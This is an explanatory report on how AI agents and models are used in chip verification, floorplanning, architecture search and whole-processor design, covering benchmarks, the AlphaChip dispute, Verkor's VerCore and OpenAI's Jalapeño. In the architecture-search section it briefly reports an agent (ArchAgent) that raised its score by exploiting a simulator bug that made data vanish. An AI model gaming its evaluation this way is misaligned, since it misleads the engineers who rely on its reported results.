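An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several blocks may use a shared resource. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, an Nvidia benchmark for formal verification, asked language models to write a property for an arbiter with three status signals: busy, hold and continued grant. The engineers intended that no two of these signals should ever be on together:

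busy + hold + continued grant ≤ 1

OpenAI's GPT-4o instead wrote a property equivalent to

NOT (busy AND hold AND continued grant)

The two agree except when exactly two signals are on:

| Signals that are on | Engineers' property | GPT-4o's property |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| One | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Three | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Suppose a bug lets the arbiter be busy and on hold at once. A formal tool could still prove GPT-4o's property for every possible input without revealing the bug.

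Properties that involve time are even easier to get wrong. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a property requiring that after an item enters a queue, data eventually leaves. GPT-4o left out an operator that requires the exit to actually happen. Without it, the property fails only if an exit becomes impossible, and the tool never reports a failure because an item could always leave on a later clock tick. A queue that never released anything would therefore pass.

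The engineers' version is incomplete too. If two items enter the queue and only one leaves, an exit has followed both entries, so the property holds even though an item has been lost. A full check needs more properties covering the number, order and contents of the items.

### Turning a specification into properties

In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 79 human-written problems. Of its answers, 91% were valid code, but only 46% were logically equivalent to the engineers' versions. Models have improved since, but valid code is still a poor guide to whether a property is useful.

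Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, gave six models the specifications of 83 designs and asked for properties. A formal tool tried to prove each property on the correct design. The researchers then applied the proved ones to 20 faulty versions of the design, each with one planted bug. These are the average results of a single run for the three best models:

| Model | Valid code | Properties proved | Bugs caught |
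|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% |

Many of the proved properties were shallow. The signals in GPT-5.2's properties were connected to 62% of the design's logic, but the proofs depended on only 22%. Much of the remaining logic could be wrong without violating any of the properties. Combining the properties from three runs caught more bugs, but still only 18.5% at best.

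Wu and colleagues also tried giving a model the faulty RTL along with the specification. This helped on some designs, including a small encryption circuit, but made the results much worse on larger ones, such as a processor core. They suggest that the model sometimes followed the faulty code instead of the specification. A property copied from faulty code can make the design appear correct, because the faulty design will satisfy it.

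These models date from 2025 and had no chance to revise their properties after seeing the formal tool's results. Agents that can revise them may well catch more bugs.

### Writing tests

The fastest progress has been on small, well-defined tasks. In June 2025, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from Nvidia's CVDP benchmark, which covers verification as well as RTL writing. On problems that models had to solve in one attempt, the best scores were 25% for writing test inputs, 11% for writing the code that checks outputs, 23% for writing properties and 53% for fixing bugs. Models often wrote invalid testbench code.

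In a 2026 blog post, Nvidia reported much higher scores for Deng and colleagues' ACE-RTL agent. The agent, running on Nvidia's open language model Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved an average of 97.1% of problems across nine categories, including all three kinds of test and property writing. The post's text doesn't give separate scores for those three. If each category counts equally, they must have averaged at least 91%, even if the agent scored 100% on the other six.

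As with RTL writing, most of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts. In one of NVIDIA's comparisons, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 65.7% of problems alone and 100% as part of the agent. The problems are also small. In the original benchmark, the average test-writing problem and its background material totaled less than 5,000 tokens, far shorter than the specification of a whole GPU.

Other researchers can't easily check the verification scores. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), a study of another chip design agent, left out 187 of the benchmark's test and property problems because they require a commercial simulator from Cadence. In July 2026 the industry group Si2 opened a public leaderboard, partly because claims about models were hard to compare or reproduce, according to Berke's *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard marks independently verified results. The latest version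 of the benchmark has 100 additional problems, with larger designs and planted bugs, according to Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* (2026).

### Building a complete testbench

Qian and colleagues' test is closer to an engineer's job. Each agent received a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, but not the design's RTL. The agent had to list the features to verify, plan the tests, and write a complete testbench with a reference model. It could simulate the testbench with the hidden design and revise its work. The designs ranged from simple logic to subsystems with over 22,000 lines of RTL.

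To succeed, a testbench had to accept the correct design, catch ten planted bugs and reach at least 90% on four measures of coverage. Its reference model also had to predict the correct design's outputs exactly. The best combination was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex agent:

| Requirement | Designs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Testbench compiles | 95 |
| Testbench accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Reference model is exact | 67 |
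| Testbench catches all ten bugs | 53 |
| All four coverage measures reach 90% | 35 |
| All requirements met | 20 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in the Claude Code agent, met all the requirements for 16 designs.

The overall score understates the agents' ability. On average, GPT-6 Astra spent only 16 minutes on each design, and its testbenches caught 86% of the planted bugs. The agents also worked without coverage figures, which engineers normally use to find untested parts of a design. With these figures and more time, the agents would probably have met the 90% requirement more often.

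Some of the mistakes are harder to fix with more computing power. Of the 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 had reference models that made wrong predictions when the researchers supplied different inputs. The same agent had written both the tests and the model, so if it misunderstood or oversimplified the specification, the two could agree and still be wrong. Having separate people write the design and its tests reduces this risk, and separate agents might too, if they don't make the same mistakes.

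Qian and colleagues also examined 50 failed attempts by this agent from an earlier round. Insufficient tests were the main problem in 35 of them, often because the tests were varied but missed the one case that mattered. For example, a network filter was supposed to accept packets with the code 0x0800. The agent tested it with several wrong codes, but none that differed from 0x0800 only in the last bit, so an error in that bit could go unnoticed.

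Other tests got the timing wrong. In one, the agent held a serial port's input steady for 64 clock ticks, so a faulty design that read the input one tick late would still have read the right value. Thousands of similar tests would not have exposed the fault, because the agent needed to change the input at exactly the right moment.

Brute force can also make a test unusable. In one attempt, a single phase lasted more than 94 million clock cycles, and the simulation timed out.

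### Finding the cause of a failure

When a test fails, the fault may be in the design, the testbench or the specification. An agent can read the simulator's log, trace the wrong value back through the RTL, propose a cause and run another test to check it. Qiu and colleagues' results with o3-mini show that language models can often explain faults in small designs. Companies must also assign each bug to the right engineer, and Nvidia's own language models help with this.

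The EDA company Synopsys (2026) announced an agent for this work that runs on a Microsoft research platform. In early evaluations, it cut debugging time by 25 to 40%. If debugging takes half of verification time and verification takes half of the project, that would shorten the project by about 6 to 10%.

### What the EDA companies promise

EDA companies also sell agents that combine all these steps. In July 2026 Synopsys (2026) introduced one, developed with Nvidia, that plans and runs tests, looks for gaps in coverage, writes more tests to fill them and investigates failures. Synopsys says it produces verified RTL up to 50 times as fast as "traditional verification workflows" without the company's agents, with 20% better coverage. In the announcement, Synopsys doesn't describe those workflows further, name the designs it tested or say how many there were. Customers were still evaluating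 the product at the time.

Cadence similarly says its ChipStack agent can cut a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day, a speedup of over 40 times. Futurum Group's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex* (2026) attributes the figure to Nvidia. In the process Nvidia presented, OpenAI's Codex directs Cadence's agent, which runs the simulator and the formal tool. But Cadence wrote that Nvidia's engineers "will use" these agents, so the figure may not describe their everyday work yet. A project can also involve many such loops, and some may be much harder to automate than others.

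Even if the claims are right, faster verification would shorten only part of the schedule. If verification takes half of a project and doesn't overlap with other work, making it 50 times as fast would shorten the project by 49%. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also trying to speed up the computing by running simulation and formal verification tools on its own Vera processors.

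In Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, most often for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The survey counted older machine learning methods as well as language models. Only 9.0% had integrated AI broadly across the verification process. The main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, finding good data and trusting the results, rather than cost.

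## How does AI search among chip architectures and floorplans?

AI tools search by trying many designs in simulation and using the results to choose what to try next. Nvidia uses agents this way to compare chip architectures, but has published little about them. Much more is public about floorplanning, the positioning of a chip's large blocks. Nvidia's AutoDMP tunes the settings of a fast conventional placement program, while Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning (RL). Google has used AlphaChip to help design four generations of its AI chips, but in the most detailed outside tests, a commercial tool usually produced layouts with less wire in a tiny fraction of the time.

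### More designs than anyone can simulate

An architect who considers eight possible numbers of cores, six cache sizes, five memory bandwidths and four number formats has 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 960 designs to compare. Choosing where to place each block on the chip adds far more options. Five different blocks that each fill one square can be placed on a grid of 100 squares in about 9 billion ways. Engineers call the search through such options design-space exploration.

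One design is rarely best on every measure. Suppose design A finishes a task in 10 milliseconds and takes up 800 square millimetres, B takes 12 milliseconds and 600 square millimetres, and C takes 13 milliseconds and 700 square millimetres. The architect can discard C because B is both faster and smaller. A is faster than B but larger, so both stay on the Pareto front, like PrefixRL's best adders.

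*LUMINA* (2026) describes a language model system that searches among 4.7 million possible GPU designs. Simulating them all on one machine, at one hour each, would take more than 500 years. The system reads the simulator's code to learn how the parts of the GPU interact, then varies the design choices to see which ones matter. It uses what it learns to write rules for improving a design, and corrects the rules as results arrive. It also looks for the bottleneck in each design, because adding cores doesn't help if the existing ones are waiting for memory.

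In 20 steps, the system found six designs that were faster and smaller than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. But the designs exist only in a simulator, and the system was searching for GPUs to run AI models, whereas Nvidia also sold the A100 for scientific computing.

### What is public about Nvidia's agents

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's agents run many experiments, evaluate different directions and narrow down the workable configurations. The article doesn't quote Dally on this or give any figures, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a paper on the agents. But its researchers have described agents that work on design software in a similar way.

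Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, had agents rewrite ABC, a widely used open-source program for logic synthesis. With the researchers' additions, it has 1.2 million lines of code. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each round went as follows:

1. A planning agent studied the results so far and decided which part of the program to change.
2. A coding agent rewrote that part. One agent handled the order of the optimisation steps, another the simplification of logic, and a third the choice of library cells.
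3. The system compiled the program and checked formally that the circuits it produced still computed the same functions.
4. A cluster of 87 servers ran the new version on all the test circuits, using eight different sequences of steps.
5. The system kept changes that improved the results and undid those that made them worse. It could also keep a mixed result if the planner expected it to combine well with other changes.

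A round took two to three hours and cost $60 to $80 in model usage. The whole project cost about $2,400. The final version reduced the product of circuit area and delay by an average of 8.3% compared with a version of ABC that already included several published extensions. Those extensions, written by people, had already reduced it by about 17% compared with plain ABC, roughly twice the agents' reduction. The agents also used results from the test circuits to guide their changes, so the gain may be smaller on other circuits.

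Yu and Ren found that the agents were good at adjusting thresholds and refining the program's existing methods, but failed more often when they tried entirely new algorithms. In an earlier Nvidia project, from 2025, agents rewrote a satisfiability solver, the kind of program some cell layout tools use. The resulting solvers beat the human-written winners of an international competition.

In both projects, a program could prove each result correct, an advantage that architecture agents lack. An architecture simulator is only an approximation, and an agent may find its errors before finding a better chip. *ArchAgent* (2026) reports such a case in the design of a processor's cache. The simulator did not properly support writes that skip the cache, so the data vanished instead of continuing to main memory. The agent's design scored higher by exploiting this bug. Nothing flagged the error because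 the simulator measures speed without checking whether programs still compute the right answers.

People also decide much of what an agent can find. In *Agentic Architect* (2026), which covers parts of ordinary processors, architects choose the starting design, the goals and the hardware budget. One result was a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instructions a program will need next. It gave the processor 97.6% of the speed it had with a leading predictor and took up 10.6% of the area. An architect still has to decide whether the saved area is worth the lost speed.

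It is also unclear how much these agents understand about hardware. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents did much better with structured feedback from a simulator. They may be reasoning about caches and cores, or just be good at adjusting numbers until a score improves.

### AutoDMP: tuning a fast placer

Once the architecture and logic are settled, engineers make a floorplan. Its main pieces are macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories. A design may have a few hundred macros among millions of standard cells, and a badly placed macro can force thousands of wires to go around it. Designers traditionally place macros by hand, often along the edges, which leaves a continuous space for the standard cells.

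Agnesina, Rajvanshi and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDMP*, describe Nvidia's way of automating this. It uses DREAMPlace, an open-source program that places macros and standard cells together on a GPU. DREAMPlace minimises

wire length + λ × crowding

where λ is a number that grows during the run. All the components start close together, which keeps the wires short but makes them overlap. As λ rises, crowding costs more and the components spread out, rather like electric charges that repel each other.

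The result depends heavily on the program's settings. For example, starting the components in the upper right instead of the centre can produce a completely different floorplan. AutoDMP therefore searches for good values of 16 settings, including the starting position, the empty margin around each macro and the limits on how fast λ grows.

AutoDMP chooses settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to predict which settings are worth trying. It divides the earlier trials into good and poor, and estimates how common each setting is in each group. If a margin of a certain width is three times as common among the good trials as among the poor ones, it is a promising choice for the next trial. The method needs no neural network and no training on other chips.

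For each design, AutoDMP tries 1,000 combinations of settings, 16 at a time, on a workstation with four GPUs. It scores the floorplans on wire length, density and congestion (how crowded the wiring is likely to be), and finds the Pareto front. Many floorplans on the front look alike, so it sorts them into five groups and picks one from each. A commercial tool then completes those five layouts, which takes much longer but gives realistic figures for timing and power.

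The table compares the best of the five with the commercial tool's own floorplan for three open-source processor designs. Lateness is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines, so a design with zero lateness meets its timing.

| Design | Macros | Wire, commercial tool | Wire, AutoDMP | Lateness, commercial tool | Lateness, AutoDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 4.10 m | 3.94 m | 102 ns | 34 ns |
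| BlackParrot | 220 | 22.26 m | 22.08 m | 70 ns | 0 ns |
| MemPool | 320 | 110.6 m | 112.0 m | 3,596 ns | 4,708 ns |

AutoDMP clearly improved timing on the first two designs but worsened it on the third, MemPool, which has 2.7 million standard cells. When the commercial tool kept only AutoDMP's macro positions for MemPool and placed the standard cells itself, lateness fell to 2,913 nanoseconds, less than with the tool's own floorplan. Wire length and power hardly changed.

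The comparison favours AutoDMP because it sets the best of five AutoDMP attempts against a single run of the commercial tool. Agnesina and colleagues say the figures show only that the approach is viable, since the set of designs is small and industrial design is more complicated. The search took only three and a half hours for MemPool, whereas NVIDIA's *AutoDMP Optimizes Macro Placement for Chip Design with AI and GPUs* gives over ten hours on 20 GPUs and 200 CPUs as an example of what the RL approach needs.

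Dally said at the time that new processes no longer make each transistor cheaper, so Nvidia has to improve its chips "by being more clever on the design" (Cyprus Mail). But *C3PO*, a later Nvidia paper, reports that industry has hardly adopted GPU-based placers like DREAMPlace because their results in power, speed and area fall well short of those from established commercial tools (Lu, Hsiao and colleagues). C3PO is Nvidia's attempt to close that gap.

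### AlphaChip: placing blocks one at a time

Google's researchers published their method in the journal *Nature* in June 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. It divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters, so that the agent doesn't have to deal with millions of separate cells. The agent then places the macros one by one on the grid. After the last macro, a conventional program positions the clusters, and the agent receives a score based on

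proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Outside researchers used these weights in their tests, partly on the advice of Google's engineers. A lower cost gives a higher reward. The cost is called a proxy because it stands in for the speed, power and area of the finished chip, which take far longer to measure.

The agent gets its reward only at the end, so on Ariane it makes 133 decisions before it learns whether any of them were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn. To address this, Google pre-trains the agent on other blocks, so it needs only some further training on the new one.

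The researchers reported in *Nature* that the method took under six hours and that its floorplans matched or beat those of human designers on all the main measures, including power, performance and area. They also reported better results than with RePlAce, an academic placement program, or simulated annealing, the search method NVCell uses to arrange transistors.

Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits AlphaChip with helping to design four generations of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that applies AI to the whole chip design process. At GTC 2026, Dean still presented Google's use of AI for chip layout as a success, according to Computer Weekly.

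### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first challenge to the *Nature* method came in 2022 from another group at Google, which concluded that simulated annealing performed better when properly implemented. A team at the University of California San Diego then rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested the method fairly. Google also published an addendum to the *Nature* paper in 2024 and released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip. The San Diego team repeated its experiments in response. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they revised in late 2025, list the objections and what they changed:

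| Google's objection | Change in the new tests |
|---|---|
| The agent had no pre-training | They used Google's pre-trained agent and also trained one themselves |
| Training may have stopped too early | They doubled it from 200 rounds to 400 |
| The tests used old 45 and 12 nm processes | They added designs in 7 nm processes |
| There was too little computing power | They raised the number of data-collecting jobs from 26 to 256 |

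Goldie and colleagues had also objected that the earlier work lacked peer review. *MAGE* (2026), a paper on placing macros with AI agents, lists the new assessment as a 2025 academic journal article.

The team still used fewer machines than Google, which ran 512 data-collecting jobs. The team argues, based on Google's documentation, that using fewer machines makes training slower but not worse. On Google's only public test design, the team's AlphaChip runs achieved a lower proxy cost than Google's published reference, so the team was evidently running the program correctly.

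Cheng and colleagues then had a commercial tool complete each layout. These are the results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process:

| Floorplan by | Proxy cost | Wire | Lateness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 11.2 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
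| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 19 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

The human floorplan had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. The two methods that directly minimised proxy cost achieved low scores, but their finished layouts had the longest wires and missed their timing targets by the most. At least on this design, AlphaChip was learning to optimise a proxy cost that was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout.

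The pattern was less extreme elsewhere. The team tested three designs in three processes, and Cadence's placer needed the least wire in eight of the nine cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. AlphaChip came closer to simulated annealing, which had shorter wires in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six, but more lateness in six. Whether annealing is better therefore depends on which measure matters most, though it used far less computing. On BlackParrot it needed 896 CPU-hours, against 21,507 for AlphaChip if one GPU counts as ten CPUs.

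Google was right that pre-training can matter, since it cut AlphaChip's wire length on BlackParrot by 31%. But on the smaller Ariane design in the same process, the pre-trained agent used 7% more wire than one trained from scratch, and Google wrote in its 2022 instructions that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on that design. The team's own pre-trained agent always had a higher proxy cost than Google's, which suggests that good pre-training is hard to reproduce from the public instructions.

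The critics Cheng and Kahng also have an interest, because they helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google reported beating. But they have published their code, scripts and test results, so others can check their work. According to Cheng and colleagues, Google had not released all the code and data behind the *Nature* paper by November 2025, and some parts of the public program are available only in a form that outsiders can't read.

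By 2026 the two sides were still arguing about partly different questions. The public tests are strong evidence that AlphaChip is not generally better than commercial tools or human experts. They don't show that it failed on TPUs, where Google could pre-train it on many similar blocks and have its engineers choose the best results. Google's use of it on four TPU generations shows that the company found it helpful, but doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

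Research has moved towards agents that improve the placement software itself. In *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) describe agents that place macros and others that rewrite an open-source placement program. They name evaluation as one of the remaining bottlenecks.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair test has to compare the finished layouts, after routing, because a ranking by proxy cost can be almost the reverse of the ranking by timing. It also has to start every method on equal terms, which the San Diego tests may not have done. Before comparing the methods, the team had Cadence's placer make a floorplan and used it to guide synthesis. All the methods received a netlist that suited that floorplan, which could have given Cadence's placer an advantage.

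Competing methods also need similar chances to improve. Cheng and colleagues improved their simulated annealing's proxy cost by up to 26% just by running 80 searches in parallel and repeatedly replacing the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. Comparing RL with the simpler version could have shown a larger advantage for RL. A commercial tool's default run is likewise weak evidence of what an experienced engineer could get from it by trying five settings, as AutoDMP does.

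For a fair comparison with AI, human designers need to know the goal and have a realistic amount of time. The experts in the San Diego tests spent less than 12 hours on each design, and a team working on a real product might spend longer. The comparison should also count the time designers take, because a slightly worse floorplan that is ready in 20 minutes lets architects test more ideas.

Google could run such a test on TPU blocks without revealing their design by publishing only relative results. Cheng and colleagues did this for the confidential 12-nanometre process in their study, reporting wire length and power as ratios to AlphaChip's results. A similar table for a few TPU blocks would show how AlphaChip's floorplans compare with those from a current commercial tool and Google's own engineers, which can't be determined from public designs.

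## How far is AI from designing a whole chip?

An AI agent can now turn a short specification into the finished layout of a tiny processor without human help. The startup Verkor reported such a run in March 2026, but the processor exists only as a layout. The best example of AI's role in a large chip is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor, which competes with Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI's models sped up parts of its design, but engineers made the decisions, and Broadcom's engineers did most of the physical design.

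### What Dally hopes for

"I'd love to simply say, 'Design me a new GPU,'" Dally said at GTC, according to Computer Weekly. He would like to then go skiing for a couple of days and come back to find it done, but he admitted that this is a long way off.

Dally expects a master agent to direct specialised agents, which would negotiate the architecture as human engineers do in meetings. Engineers need those meetings because the blocks of a chip share limited area and power. If one group wants to double the size of a cache and another has no room for it in the floorplan, someone has to work out which choice is better for the whole chip.

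### A processor from 219 words

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* mentions an AI-designed processor from a startup it calls "Verkoran" and dates the startup's paper to April. The startup is called Verkor, and its paper, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), is dated 11 March 2026, a week before Dally spoke. The paper describes an agent that runs on existing language models and designed several versions of a processor in 12 hours.

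The processor, VerCore, uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can build a processor for. It works with 32-bit whole numbers and can multiply but not divide. It is pipelined, meaning it reads the inputs for one instruction while doing the arithmetic for the previous one.

Verkor gave the agent only 219 words of requirements, but they settled much of the architecture. The processor had to have five pipeline stages and start instructions one at a time, in program order. The requirements also specified the connections to the caches and when signals had to arrive within each clock tick. The processor had to average at most 1.5 ticks per instruction, with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The agent's overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test for small processors. Verkor also gave it manuals, a compiler and Spike, a program that simulates how a correct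 RISC-V processor behaves.

The agent then worked through these steps:

1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing short programs through the pipeline, tick by tick. A sub-agent's review of the multiplier found no critical problems but raised two major concerns and three minor ones.
2. It wrote the RTL for each module along with a testbench, and fixed the module until it passed.
3. It ran whole programs on the complete design and compared every result with Spike's.
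4. It laid out the processor with OpenROAD, an open-source set of placement and routing tools, then changed the RTL wherever signals arrived too late.

One bug the agent fixed involved a jump to another part of a program. By the time the processor had calculated where to jump, it had already fetched the next instruction in line, which it should have discarded. Instead, it carried out that instruction and wrote a number to register 5, when the program should have written to register 2. The agent noticed that this third write didn't match Spike's, traced the signals back and found that the logic for discarding instructions was broken.

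The agent also took different designs all the way to a finished layout. Some lost two ticks whenever the program jumped, and others lost one. The agent found that the design that lost one tick could run fast enough, even though it had to fit more logic into a single tick.

The best version runs at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this to an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. They stopped the run after a certain number of tokens, so the agent might have improved the design further had it continued.

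Verkor had tested the processor only in simulation, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The layout uses an academic 7-nanometre design kit, so a manufacturer couldn't make the processor without a new layout. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the requirements don't mention virtual memory, which Linux normally needs, and the test programs the paper names are much smaller than Linux.

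Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions had already manufactured a small AI-designed processor, according to *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*. It performed about as well as Intel's i486, which was then about 30 years old, and they tested it in a small computer that could run Linux. Verkor's claim to be first therefore covers only autonomous agents that take a complete processor from specification to layout.

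### Where Verkor's agent went wrong

Krishna and colleagues report that the agent often made poor architectural choices and recognised them only when it saw the timing results. When one design was too slow, it started a major reorganisation of the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause.

It also treated Verilog like ordinary software. Verilog describes circuits that all work at the same time, whereas the lines of an ordinary program run one after another. The agent once concluded that it could speed up the circuit by reducing the number of lines that depended on one another. The timing reports showed that this was wrong, so the mistake wasted time but did not end up in the final design. Krishna and colleagues blame the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data, which seems plausible.

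The agent's dependence on explicit requirements may be harder to fix. It sometimes produced a much worse processor when it wasn't given the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction. When it was given the limit, it built a counter into its testbench and checked its own work. An experienced designer would have known, without being told, that the processor shouldn't waste ticks.

OpenAI had a similar problem in tests it published in November 2026. Its models designed two small RISC-V processors from written specifications and tried to speed up existing versions of the same processors. All five models scored higher when they started from the specification, 凤凰网 reports. But the new designs could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions, which may partly explain their higher scores. OpenAI says future tests need stricter requirements, limits on area and timing checks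 after layout.

The tests show rapid progress. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at speeding up one of the two processors. But a GPU has far more features than either processor, and a team would have to write down and test every feature it wanted to keep.

### A coordinator and its workers

The closest published system to Dally's master agent may be one from the University of Tokyo. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes how agents turned a very simple processor into one that can start three instructions per tick and run them in a different order from the program. For part of the project, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the work, and a smaller model from Alibaba wrote and analysed the RTL.

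A person set the goals for each stage, suggested major changes such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and testing. According to the records for three of the improvements in the final processor, the person sent the coordinator 11 messages, and the coordinator gave the workers 18 tasks and 24 reviews. The agents considered 29 versions but tested only two on real hardware.

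That hardware was an FPGA, a ready-made chip that can be configured to emulate circuits. Building a version for the FPGA and running CoreMark on it took 24.5 minutes, compared with almost four hours for a simulation. This made it practical to run longer tests, and one of them revealed a serious flaw.

The agents had added circuits that predict what a program will do next. In a short test of 10 CoreMark rounds, the new version needed fewer clock cycles than the old one. Over 8,000 rounds, it needed 10% more than the old one. The new version suddenly became slower at round 238 and stayed that way.

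A worker traced the slowdown to a predictor that decides whether to delay reading from memory. An out-of-order processor can read a value before an earlier instruction has finished changing it, and must then repeat the read. After one such mistake, the predictor made that read wait for earlier writes every time. This prevented the mistake from happening again, but it also meant the predictor had no way to detect that a shorter wait might be enough. The coordinator asked for a solution and chose one that needed no extra memory.

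It is encouraging that the agents found and fixed a subtle problem themselves, though they could do so because someone had given them a fast way to run long tests. A GPU is too large for a single FPGA of this kind, and many of its problems may appear only when it runs real software for a long time.

The finished processor scores 5.61 CoreMark per megahertz, 12% more than NaxRiscv, the best open-source design in the comparison. But it uses over twice as much FPGA logic and has a lower clock rate. At their published clock rates, NaxRiscv would score about 778 in total and the agents' processor 731. The comparison is rough, partly because NaxRiscv's figures come from a faster grade of FPGA.

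The coordinator and its workers resemble a manager and staff more than the negotiating teams Dally described. The workers received tasks with acceptance criteria and reported back, but none represented a block with competing needs. Itoh and Kadomoto also used a single agent for part of the work, but they don't report which arrangement worked better.

### What OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a much larger project. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with Broadcom, which helped turn the design into silicon and supplied networking technology. Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. OpenAI's engineers designed the architecture around the needs of language models.

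In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that AI models helped engineers explore different implementations, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI had started using GPT-4o for the project in early 2025, so some of this help came from models that are now quite old.

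Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said the models gave engineers "superpowers", according to *OpenAIが自前LLMでチップ設計を回した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. The models let engineers try more designs, but the engineers still made the final decisions. OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people, including those working on software and the supply chain but not Broadcom's staff. Broadcom took over once the design existed as logic gates and did most of the physical design.

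OpenAI's engineers also worked around the confusion between hardware and software by using XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google. XLS converts circuit descriptions written in C++ or a language similar to Rust into Verilog. The early models were better at writing these descriptions than Verilog because the descriptions resemble ordinary software. Newer models can work with Verilog directly.

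The models were useful again when the first chips came back from the factory in May 2026. In about 40 hours, they raised the speed of one important routine from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical maximum to 88.94%. The size of the improvement means little because the starting point was so low, but reaching that speed so quickly is impressive. Ho expects such work to shorten the time between the first samples and mass production.

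OpenAI's later work with AMD suggests that the models can also help established design teams. The models improved blocks of AMD's flagship GPU in less than five months, which OpenAI estimates would normally take about a year. AMD has also confirmed smaller improvements, of less than 10%, in important blocks of its next flagship CPU. In both cases the models improved existing designs, which are easier to check than a new architecture.

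### How fast was Jalapeño's development?

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Technews reports that the nine months began when the RTL code was ready. If so, they exclude much of the architecture work.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and arrive at about 16 months. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, gives the same dates. The choice of starting point and end point makes a large difference:

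| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial design, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Start of the project, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months |
| Start of the project, mid-2024 | Planned first use, end of 2026 | About 30 months |

Krishna and colleagues say a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months, but they use this range both for reaching tape-out and for reaching the market. Sixteen months to tape-out is slightly faster than the range, and 30 months to first use is within it. Even 30 months would be quick for a company that had never made a chip and had to hire a team first.

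Large-scale production will take longer still. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems that year. Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips to arrive towards the end of 2027.

The time AI saved is also hard to estimate. Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI cut the typical development time in half, but the models were only one reason. In June, OpenAI also credited Broadcom's expertise and the close cooperation between its own hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues mention generous spending, practical design choices and an exceptionally strong team. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how long the same team would have needed without AI.

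The team was also small, with 100 people working for 16 months. That is about 133 person-years, less than 5% of the 3,000 that Dally gives for a new GPU. But the OpenAI figure leaves out Broadcom's work, Dally's may cover more than one chip, and Jalapeño has a narrower purpose than a GPU.

### How do these designs compare with a leading GPU?

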